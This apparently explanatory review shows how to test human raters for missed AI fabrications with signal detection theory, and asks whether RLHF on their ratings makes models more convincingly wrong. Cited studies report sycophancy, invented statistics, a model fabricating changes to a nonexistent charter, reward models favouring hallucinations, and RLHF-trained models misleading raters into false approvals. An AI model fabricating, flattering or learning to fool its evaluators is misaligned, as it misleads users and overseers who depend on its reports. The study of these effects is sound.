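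Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, argued that the data didn't justify Carlson's verdict. Carlson had originally planned to count how often the astrologers placed the right profile either first or second. Ertel did this count and found 86 cases out of 116, against about 77 expected by chance (p = 0.054). The astrologers had also scored each profile from 1 to 10, and their scores correlated weakly with the right answer (p = 0.037). Ertel called this second result a replication, but it adds little to the first because the same astrologers had scored and ranked the same profiles. Nearly all the excess over chance in the count came from second choices, and Ertel himself thought the results too weak to support astrology.

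His criticisms of the design are more useful. Two profiles drawn at random will sometimes resemble the right one, which makes the task harder than it needs to be, and 116 choices are too few to detect a small effect. The margin of error around Carlson's 34% runs from about 26% to 43%, so Carlson could reject the astrologers' predicted 50% but not a true success rate of 40%.

### Building the test for raters

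A test for raters starts with questions whose answers the tester can look up, such as one question about each of several inspection reports. Each question needs a grounded answer and a fabricated one of the same length and tone. The 3 mm and 7 mm answers are not quite a fair pair, because the first cites a section of the report while the second gives a date, and raters may trust dates more. A better partner for the 3 mm answer would be "The inspector found a 7 mm crack at pier 3, recorded in section 6," because both answers would then have one measurement, one pier and one section number.

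To get the most realistic fabrications, the tester can ask a model the question without giving it the report and keep the wrong answers. The tester can then edit the grounded answers to match the style of the fabrications. Each rater should see only one answer to each question, since anyone who sees both the fabricated and the grounded answer will realise that at least one is wrong.

Some of the wrong answers should be mismatch controls, which pair a text with the wrong person, document or question. If the report on a neighbouring bridge records a 5 mm crack at pier 4, the tester can present that finding as the answer about this bridge. Because an inspector wrote it, nothing in the wording suggests invention. Mismatch controls can also show how little the wear answer has to do with this bridge. Raters who have the documents should accept the 3 mm answer alongside the right report and reject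 it alongside the neighbouring bridge's, but they will probably accept the wear answer alongside either.

Raters who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. The tester can avoid this by seeding the raters' normal work with known fabrications and counting how many they catch. The tester must also include known grounded answers, because otherwise a rater who rejected everything would get a perfect score. As in Carlson's experiment, random codes should hide which answers are fabricated, and the people who brief the raters shouldn't know either.

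The rater decides whether to accept each answer as correct and rates their confidence, perhaps from 1 (guessing) to 4 (certain). It is best to keep answers short and ask for a single verdict on each. Carlson had his volunteers judge every section of each reading separately, and those who liked a reading best overall also ranked nearly all its sections first. He couldn't tell whether they had judged the sections independently, so he discarded those data.

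Raters' confidence is worth recording because it can have little to do with their accuracy. Clearer Thinking's *does astrology work* tested 152 astrologers on 12 questions, each with five birth charts to choose from, and their results were indistinguishable from guessing. Guessing would average 2.4 correct answers, but Clearer Thinking reports that even the least experienced astrologers thought they had got 5 right. Carlson's astrologers were no better at knowing when they were right. They gave 19 profiles a score of 9 or 10, but only five of those were correct, according to figures Ertel read off Carlson's graphs.

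The tester should run the whole test both with and without the source. The version with the source serves the same purpose as Carlson's CPI check. If raters can't tell fabricated answers from grounded ones even when they have the inspection report, either they aren't reading it or something is wrong with the items.

### Separating discernment from strictness

The test produces two basic figures. H is the share of grounded answers that raters accept, and F, the false approval rate, is the share of fabricated answers they accept. A low F can mean that raters are good at spotting fabrications, or just that they reject a lot of answers.

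Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each answer leaves the rater with an impression of how solid it is. Grounded answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the rater accepts whatever comes above some personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that grounded and fabricated answers make, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

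d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means raters accept fabricated answers as often as grounded ones. A negative c means they lean towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them. For Dean's horoscopes, H and F were both 0.95, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.64, so people accepted nearly all the horoscopes and did not distinguish the grounded ones from the fabricated ones.

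Suppose that raters without the inspection reports accept 85% of grounded answers and 60% of fabricated ones. Since z(0.85) = 1.036 and z(0.60) = 0.253, d′ is 1.036 − 0.253 ≈ 0.78, and c is −½ × (1.036 + 0.253) ≈ −0.64. The tester then warns the raters that many answers contain invented details and repeats the test with new items. Finally, the tester shows them the inspection reports. The table gives made-up results for all three conditions, with equal numbers of grounded and fabricated answers.

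| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.64 | 62.5% |
| No source, after a warning | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.73 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Source shown | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.71 | −0.18 | 80% |

The warning cuts the false approval rate from 60% to 42%, but it also doubles the share of grounded answers that raters reject, from 15% to 30%. Their d′ hardly changes, so the warning has made them stricter without making them better at telling fabricated answers from grounded ones. A manager who looked only at the false approval rate would mistake this for a success. Showing the source lowers the false approval rate further, to 25%, without raising the rejection rate for grounded answers above the original 15%, and d′ more than doubles.

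Strictness can still be useful. An engineer who might send a crew to the wrong pier would probably accept some needless checking to get fewer false approvals. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to overseers who have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments that used the theory to study how well people check information an AI system extracted.

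Preference data come from comparisons, so it helps to convert d′ into the share of pairs in which a rater picks the grounded answer. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested language models on telling AI-written texts from human ones, uses the formula d′ = √2 · z(AUC), where AUC is the probability that a random text of one kind scores higher than a random text of the other. For a rater who picks the more solid-looking of two answers, AUC equals that share. A d′ of 0.78 corresponds to 71% of pairs, and 1.71 to 89%. So the raters who approved 60% of the fabrications would still pick the grounded answer in 71% of pairs, provided they were judging groundedness and not style.

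These formulas assume that impressions of grounded and fabricated answers are equally spread out, which is often untrue. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three language models on factual judgments over 168,000 trials. Cacioli compared the two spreads using a slope, which would be 1 if they were equal, and found values between 0.52 and 0.84. The usual slope for human recognition memory is about 0.80.

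The tester can use the confidence levels to check this assumption. Counting only the acceptances that raters were certain about gives a second, stricter pair of H and F. If the spreads are equal, both pairs should give about the same d′. If they aren't, a change in strictness alone can shift d′ a little, which is another reason not to read the drop from 0.78 to 0.73 as a loss of skill.

### How a test can mislead

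Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make by themselves. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, had GPT-4 write answers in many languages and then insert errors. In five of the languages, annotators with the relevant Wikipedia page marked the errors they found and rated how likely each was to fool a reader. They rated about 46% as unlikely or very unlikely to do so. That figure may be too high, because an error tends to look obvious once you have found it with the source open. But if nearly half the planted errors really are that obvious, raters could do well on such a test and still miss most of the fabrications models produce by themselves.

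The tester's labels for which answers are right can also be wrong. Suppose that raters with the source accept 85% of grounded answers and 25% of fabricated ones, but the tester has mislabelled a tenth of each kind. The measured H falls to 0.79 and F rises to 0.31, which lowers d′ from 1.71 to 1.30 because some correct judgments are counted as errors. Mislabelling can happen because an invented detail may turn out to be true, or may appear in a part of the report that nobody checked. It is safer to have two people compare each answer with the source and to drop any item they disagree about.

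Those two people shouldn't start from the label they are checking. In the study by ul Islam and colleagues, annotators agreed more with GPT-4's record of its own errors than with one another. For the 50 answers that all the annotators in a language had marked, the final human labels came from whichever annotator agreed most with GPT-4, which makes them a weaker check on GPT-4's labels.

Differences in length or tone can also distort d′. If the fabricated answers are longer, d′ will come out too low when raters like long answers and too high when they distrust them. Clues in the wording can also affect the result. *Astrology For the Physicist* (Kelly, Dean and Saklofske, 2020) reviewed experiments in which people tried to pick their own astrological reading out of several. People did better when the readings contained clues such as well-known star-sign traits, and couldn't do it when there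 were none. A version of Carlson's control group would catch this problem in a test of raters. The tester shows the answers to other people without the questions or sources and asks them to guess which are grounded. If they beat chance, the wording contains clues.

Mismatch controls can be too easy. Anyone would reject an answer about a dam when the question was about a bridge. Suppose 20 of the 100 fabricated answers are that obvious and raters reject them all, while still accepting 60% of the rest. F drops from 0.60 to 0.48, and d′ rises from 0.78 to 1.09, although the raters are no better at the hard cases. Ertel made the opposite complaint about Carlson's profiles, that they could be too alike. The neighbouring bridge is a good source of mismatches if the tester checks that its report differs on the point in question.

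The share of fabrications in the test also matters. An even split gives precise estimates, but raters who expect half the answers to be false will probably be more suspicious than they are at work. *Represented but misread* told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, to change the models' bias while in theory leaving their sensitivity alone. A value of c from an evenly split test may therefore not carry over to ordinary work, and the share of correct verdicts certainly doesn't. In the table, the warning raised that share slightly. If only one answer in ten were fabricated, the same H and F would mean that the warning lowered it from about 81% to 69%, because most of the extra rejections would be of grounded answers. Seeded items can keep fabrications as rare as they are in real work, but the tester then needs many more items to include enough fabrications.

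### How many items to use

Carlson worked out his sample size in advance. The standard error of a proportion p from n choices is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a chance rate of one third and 128 people, it is about 0.042, so the predicted success rate of one half would be four standard errors above chance. People dropped out, leaving 116.

The corresponding formula for d′ is

SE(d′)² = H(1 − H) / (n₁ · φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ · φ(z(F))²)

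where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of judgments on grounded and fabricated answers, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the raters without a source, 25 judgments of each kind give a d′ of 0.78 with a 95% margin of ±0.78, which is almost useless. With 100 of each the margin is ±0.39, and with 400 it is ±0.19.

A sensible minimum is 100 grounded and 100 fabricated answers in each condition. That is enough to show that raters do better than chance and to detect an effect as large as that of showing the source, which would usually take about 75 of each. It isn't enough to show that the warning made no difference, because the margin of error on the change in d′ is about ±0.53, so a real improvement could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to ±0.2 would take about 700 judgments of each kind in each condition.

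These calculations treat every judgment as independent, but judgments of the same item may not be. Ten people who judge the same ten fabrications produce 100 judgments, but if one fabrication has an obvious flaw, all ten people may catch it. Extra raters therefore can't fully replace extra items. *Represented but misread* accounts for this kind of dependence by resampling whole groups of texts that share a source when it calculates its margins of error. For a test of raters, the hundred pairs should come from a hundred different documents if possible, with several people judging each answer.

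Each rater would then see 50 grounded and 50 fabricated answers, which leaves a margin of about ±0.55 on one person's d′. That is precise enough to spot a rater who can't tell the answers apart at all when most colleagues can, but not to rank the rest. Some raters will also accept every grounded answer or reject every fabricated one, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half an answer to the number accepted and one to the total, so 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51, or 0.99.

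## What raters miss and what they prefer

Researchers who study ratings of model answers usually count the errors raters report or record which of two answers raters choose. Both measures are simpler than d′. Choices are hard to interpret because a rater who picks a fabricated answer may have believed it, or may have doubted it and liked it anyway.

### Errors that crowdworkers didn't report

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked at errors and preferences. The models it tested are now old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current ones, but raters' habits have probably changed less.

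The first experiment used 900 answers to prompts that asked for a summary of a news article, a product description based on a specification, or instructions for a task. Four models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained. A separate group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

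Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals of reasonable requests lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies (errors that misrepresented something in the prompt) lowered it much less. The crowdworkers may still have cared about facts, because the estimate relied on errors that other crowdworkers had reported, and people can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed.

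The crowdworkers were at least paying attention. Some pairs included a mismatch control, an answer the model had written to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated it lower than the other answer in over 97% of these pairs. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, although swapping the prompt affects neither. They had apparently decided that the answer was bad and then marked it down on everything. If so, a good first impression could also make them miss errors.

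The second experiment tested whether an assertive tone creates such an impression. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

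| Tone requested | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowdworkers | Inconsistencies: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the authors did throughout, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. It may be more worrying that they reported few inconsistencies in summaries, since they only had to compare each summary with the article in the prompt to find them. Raters evidently don't always use the source, even when it is on the screen.

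The table also gives a rough minimum for the false approval rate. If every factual error the crowdworkers reported was one that the authors had also found, the crowdworkers caught 2.2 of every 24.6 assertive answers with an error and approved the other 91%. The figure is 79% for answers with no requested tone and 43% for cautious ones. If some of their reports were false alarms, the crowdworkers missed even more.

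The authors found half as many factual errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, but crowdworkers reported three times as many. Assertive wording may make raters worse at telling right from wrong (a loss of sensitivity, d′), or cautious wording may just make them suspicious of everything (a shift in response bias, c). The published rates can't separate these explanations because they don't show which answers each group marked.

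### How far to trust the authors' labels

The authors concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they expected to find, and they could hardly avoid noticing an answer's tone while checking it. If they were stricter than the crowdworkers by the same amount on all answers, the gap would be the same size in every row. Their strictness could produce the trend only if they were especially strict with assertive answers, which is possible for people testing this hypothesis.

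The counts are also small, since the authors' percentages match 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. By a rough calculation, the gap between crowdworkers and authors was 17 percentage points wider for assertive answers, give or take 15. The effect of tone is therefore less certain than the finding that crowdworkers reported far fewer errors overall than the authors did.

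Even that finding describes groups of crowdworkers more than individuals. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined about four people's verdicts on each answer, broadly by majority, so anyone who alone caught an error would have been outvoted. They used a similar set-up in the second experiment.

The crowdworkers also had little time. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. The authors labelled errors that the crowdworkers missed, but this doesn't show whether the same crowdworkers would have found them if given an hour.

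Hosking and colleagues also found that crowdworkers' quality scores correlated with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68) and how complex its language seemed (0.53). The first figure probably overstates the influence of tone, because raters were answering the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and people are likely to find a good answer persuasive.

The hidden instructions provide better evidence of cause and effect. Crowdworkers gave slightly higher quality scores to answers written under the assertive instruction and the lowest scores to those written under the cautious one. But besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction tended to make answers shorter, with fewer factual claims, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model's answer under the cautious instruction included a disclaimer that it didn't know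 much about it and explained ordinary gin instead. A rater with no bias against a cautious tone could still give that answer a low score because it didn't address the question.

### Longer answers and more citations

Length and citations are easy to count, so researchers can study them in thousands of votes. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where anyone could ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models with web search, and vote for one. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. To see which features were associated with winning, the researchers added differences in length and citation count to the Bradley–Terry model.

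Raters favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in length on the normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%, and the same advantage in citations raises it to about 55%. Length mattered less when people were looking up a fact, with a coefficient of 0.156. These effects are modest, but a reward model trained on such votes would learn them.

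Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and classify each cited web page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting ones had no significant effect. If these links are causal, citing the county's home page would help the 7 mm answer almost as much as citing the inspection report would help the 3 mm answer.

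These correlations between citations and votes may not be causal, as the paper stresses. An answer with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have liked that. Some of the irrelevant pages were on closely related subjects, and the model that labelled them could have made mistakes. There is also no record of whether voters opened the links, and those who didn't would have had little chance to tell relevant pages from irrelevant ones.

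*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes between literature reviews, especially when one review had clearly more than the other. High-scoring reviews also spread their citations evenly, with at least one in each major paragraph.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the citations without changing the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for pages related to the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions. ChatGPT wrote each answer before anyone looked for sources, so the citations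 did not affect its content.

Citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but when the citations were random, the gain was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13. That is a small gain, and because it is the difference between two estimates, it could easily be zero. Ding and colleagues may still be right to conclude that even random citations increase trust. Trust was not significantly higher with five citations than with one.

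Participants could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When they looked at random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Looking at the links didn't necessarily lower their trust, because people who check may be more suspicious to begin with. But irrelevant citations probably raise trust mainly among people who never look at them.

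Length may increase trust in a similar way. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Steyvers and colleagues in which people trusted longer answers more, even when they were less accurate. Expressions of certainty such as "I am sure" also increased trust.

### Choosing an answer known to be false

In all these studies, people could have preferred a bad answer because they thought it was good. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ruled out that explanation in *Fool Me, Fool Me* by telling people which answer was false. They showed 71 crowdworkers pairs of ChatGPT answers about events more recent than the model's training data. One answer said that the model might not have the information, and the other confidently gave false information. When asked which they preferred, participants chose the false answer 69.6% of the time.

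In a repeat of the experiment, 80 people also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true or false. Anyone who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. Participants still chose the falsehood 68% of the time. They judged the sentence correctly after 85% of those choices, so they could usually tell that something in it was false.

It is less clear what they meant by "prefer". In a questionnaire, the second group agreed almost unanimously that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. They gave 1.25 to the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who believe in healthy food but buy junk food. Participants may instead have been judging which text looked more like an answer. People who wanted to know about an event would learn nothing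 about it from an admission of ignorance, and a false answer did them no harm in the experiment.

Preference data don't record why a rater chose an answer, so the reason may not matter for training the model. Teaching raters to recognise fabrications won't change their choices if they already recognise them and prefer them anyway. Raters also need to know that they should rate an honest "I can't find the report" above a fabricated answer.

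### Has anyone tested invented detail by itself?

Length, assertiveness, citations and specificity often occur together. The date in the 7 mm answer makes it both longer and more specific, and "logged on" suggests a record that someone could look up. Ding and colleagues changed only the citations. According to Oliveira, Steyvers and colleagues found that length and confident phrases had separate effects. Hosking and colleagues set out to change assertiveness but also changed length and content.

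Only partial tests of specificity exist. Miroyan and colleagues compared a model that could search the web with the same model without search, on a general chat site with citations turned off. Users had no significant preference overall, but they preferred the searching model when looking up facts. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that its answers had more precise data, dates and names. But those details came from the web and may have made the answers more accurate, which would be a good reason to prefer them.

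To study invented statistics, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on topics such as whether space tourism should be limited until safety rules improve. Each participant argued for their own opinion and rated their agreement before and after the debate. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use realistic statistics with sources, and to make them up if no real ones existed.

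Invented statistics alone made almost no difference. Participants moved towards the model's side in 43.5% of the debates with statistics and 42.7% of the plain ones. The share rose to 51% when the model also had the participant's personal details and could plan its reply by privately discussing it with copies of itself. With only 33 participants, the margins of error are about 17 points either way, so even the largest of these differences could be chance.

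Timm and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of fabricated and genuine statistics, and the model could cite figures in the plain debates too. Some statistics didn't address the participant's argument. When one participant wanted companies to disclose their effect on the climate, the model cited what disclosure would cost the companies. Someone could believe every figure in that argument without changing their mind, so persuasion is an indirect measure of whether people accept invented details as true.

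Ul Islam and colleagues measured this more directly by having annotators judge how convincing the errors were. The annotators rated 40.5% as likely or very likely to fool a reader and were neutral about another 13%. The paper counts the neutral ones when it describes more than half of the errors as convincing. Errors that fooled the annotators themselves were never rated, so the sample leaves out some of the most convincing ones. The ratings also combine invented names, unverifiable claims and subjective remarks, so they don't show whether specific errors fool more people than general ones.

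None of these studies compared invented details with equally false but vaguer claims while holding length, tone and citations fixed. The closest experiment is probably the one in which naming the Milk Duds changed mock jurors' verdicts, but it used witness testimony, and the jurors had no reason to suspect that anyone had invented the detail.

The same comparison would be easy to set up for the bridge. It needs four answers that all begin "The inspector found" and cite nothing:

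| | Specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | a 3 mm crack at pier 2 | cracking in one of the piers |
| Invented | a 7 mm crack at pier 3 | cracking in several of the piers |

Each rater would see one of the four. If raters without the report accept the 7 mm crack more often than the cracking in several piers, the invented detail has made a false claim more convincing. If they also accept the 3 mm crack more often than the cracking in one pier, by about the same margin, they are responding to detail whether or not it has a source. The tester would need many such sets, because "several" might sound less likely than "one" for reasons unrelated to detail.

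### What expertise, time and stakes change

Researchers vote differently from the public. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two sets of comparisons between answers to scientific questions: 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers and 169 by 31 PhD-level annotators. Both groups could open the cited sources.

These judges tended to prefer answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. When an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points in the large set and 6.5 in the small one. In the small set, judges also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, by about 10 points for each standard deviation. That shows careful reading, but it doesn't show that the judges checked whether the papers supported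 the claims, because a missing entry in a reference list is visible without opening the sources.

Better evidence on that point comes from *SciArena* (2025), which describes the platform the larger set came from. SciArena's users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, whereas Search Arena's users preferred more citations regardless. Length also mattered less on SciArena, with a coefficient of 0.141 against Search Arena's 0.33. But both sets of results are correlations, and the platforms differed in their questions as well as their users, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to expertise.

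Research training doesn't guarantee that raters will notice fabrication. In a study by Oliveira and colleagues, three academic researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots over several rounds. They tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, even when the references were poor. One complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief". In the last round, some prompts asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes to it anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem. With three people and no comparison group, this is more an illustration than a measurement, but one would expect researchers to notice such an error.

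The effect of time is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied how long raters had. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but the prompts and evaluation forms also changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible explanation. What raters look for also seems to matter. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores followed specific errors more closely if they had checked the answer for those errors.

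In another pair of experiments, Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues offered people a choice between an ordinary ChatGPT answer and a version with true sentences in bold and false ones crossed out. When people only had to choose, 60% preferred the ordinary version. When they also had to judge a sentence afterwards, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, 51% did. So a trivial penalty made people somewhat more willing to accept ugly but useful markings. The same penalty hardly affected the choice between a falsehood and an admission of ignorance, perhaps because the instructions had already told people which was which, so markings would have added nothing.

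An engineer deciding whether to close a lane has far more at stake than 30 seconds, and may well prefer the admission of ignorance. Some participants said such admissions increased their trust in ChatGPT. When ChatGPT itself was given the participants' age, gender and education and asked to make the choices, it picked the honest answer 71% of the time in the first experiment and 87% in the second, compared with about 30% for the people it was imitating.

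## Whether training on ratings makes models more convincing when wrong

Nobody trained a model on the choices of the people who picked a false ChatGPT answer over an admission of ignorance about 70% of the time. Training on such choices might make a model fabricate more often or make its fabrications harder to catch. Researchers have long suspected that RLHF can do this. The best-known experiment on the question seemed to confirm it, but critics have since found serious problems with its set-up.

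### How a small preference could grow

Training on ratings may make models more convincing when wrong because raters approve some fabrications. The reward model would then learn to give high scores to answers with the features that won approval, and training would make the language model produce more such answers.

Suppose raters without the inspection report choose the 7 mm answer over an honest "I can't find the report" 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted gap in scores is

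r(7 mm) − r(honest) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of the invented answer. This is a mild preference, but training doesn't stop once the model's answers match the raters' 60:40 split. It pushes the average score as high as the penalty on drifting from the original model allows. The model that does this best gives each answer the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The gap of 0.41 therefore multiplies the odds of the 7 mm answer against the honest one by e^(0.41/β). If β is 1, the factor is 1.5, and a model that originally invented a crack 10% of the time would end up doing so 14% of the time. If β is 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the factor is about 58. The same model would then invent a crack 87% of the time, although the raters' preference was no stronger.

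The argument holds only if the raters who produce training data are about as easy to mislead as the crowdworkers who missed most factual errors in assertive answers, and if enough of their comparisons involve facts they can't check. The reward model must also respond to the detail. Without the report, it can learn to recognise only what is visible in the text, such as a measurement, a date or a confident tone, so it can't detect invention and would score the 3 mm answer as highly as the 7 mm one. If the language model can open the report, training on those scores could push it towards quoting section 4, which is what the engineer wants. The scores encourage invention mainly when the model has no report to quote.

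Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation increases a flaw. Their subject is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but their theorem covers any flaw that an answer either has or lacks. In the notation used here, the share of flawed answers changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) among flawed and sound answers. If the original model never invents a crack, p is 0 and nothing changes. Optimisation can amplify a habit but doesn't create one.

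Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few high-scoring inventions can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are inventions. Nine in ten of these are clumsy and score 0, the tenth is convincing and scores 3, and every honest answer scores 1. Light training (β = 5) would reduce the share of inventions from 50% to 47%. Heavier training (β = 0.5) would instead raise it to 85%, and nearly all of those inventions would be the convincing kind. The model would then invent more often and more convincingly, even though honest answers scored higher on average before training.

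### What reward models favour

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) provide the most direct evidence about reward models and fabrication. They had a language model propose and refine descriptions of possible biases, and found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often mistakenly favoured answers with hallucinated content. It also favoured redundant spacing, which few raters can have wanted, so not every fault in a reward model reflects human taste.

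Reward models also tend to penalise honest doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, beginning some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five significantly preferred a plain wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hesitant. A reward model can reasonably score a plain right answer above a hesitant right one, but it should score both above a plain wrong answer.

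Developers can reverse a reward model's bias. An older reward model in the same study favoured long answers, as many raters do. The developers of several newer ones had selected training data to remove that bias, but these models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

A reward model can also exaggerate its raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of people and reward models on pairs in which one answer had an artificially magnified feature. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. Training against such a reward model could therefore produce more vague answers as well as more fabricated specific ones.

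Human raters favor truthful answers to some extent. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed them by more than about six percentage points.

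Users are often right, so some agreement is deserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which examined three sets of human preference data. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, but much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

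The results varied more when users made invalid moral claims. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that voters on an open site may pick what they like, while annotators asked about values may judge differently. A reward model's biases may therefore depend on whom a company asks and how it asks them.

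### A contest between convincing errors and corrections

To test the worst case, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and instructed a model to agree with them convincingly. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They then used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare that answer with a truthful correction.

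The reward model scored a well-written wrong answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, usually outscoring the wrong answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the wrong answer still won 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access compared the wrong answers with the explained corrections. They mostly preferred the corrections but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery probably doesn't explain their mistakes. Like the bridge raters, they had to choose between two persuasive texts without being able to check either.

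### Before and after RLHF

These comparisons show what a reward model would score highly, but not how training on those scores changes a model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) had people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage but had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

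For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments about similar passages, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because a pilot study showed that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

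| Training | Rise in approval (points) | False approval rate, before → after | Wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

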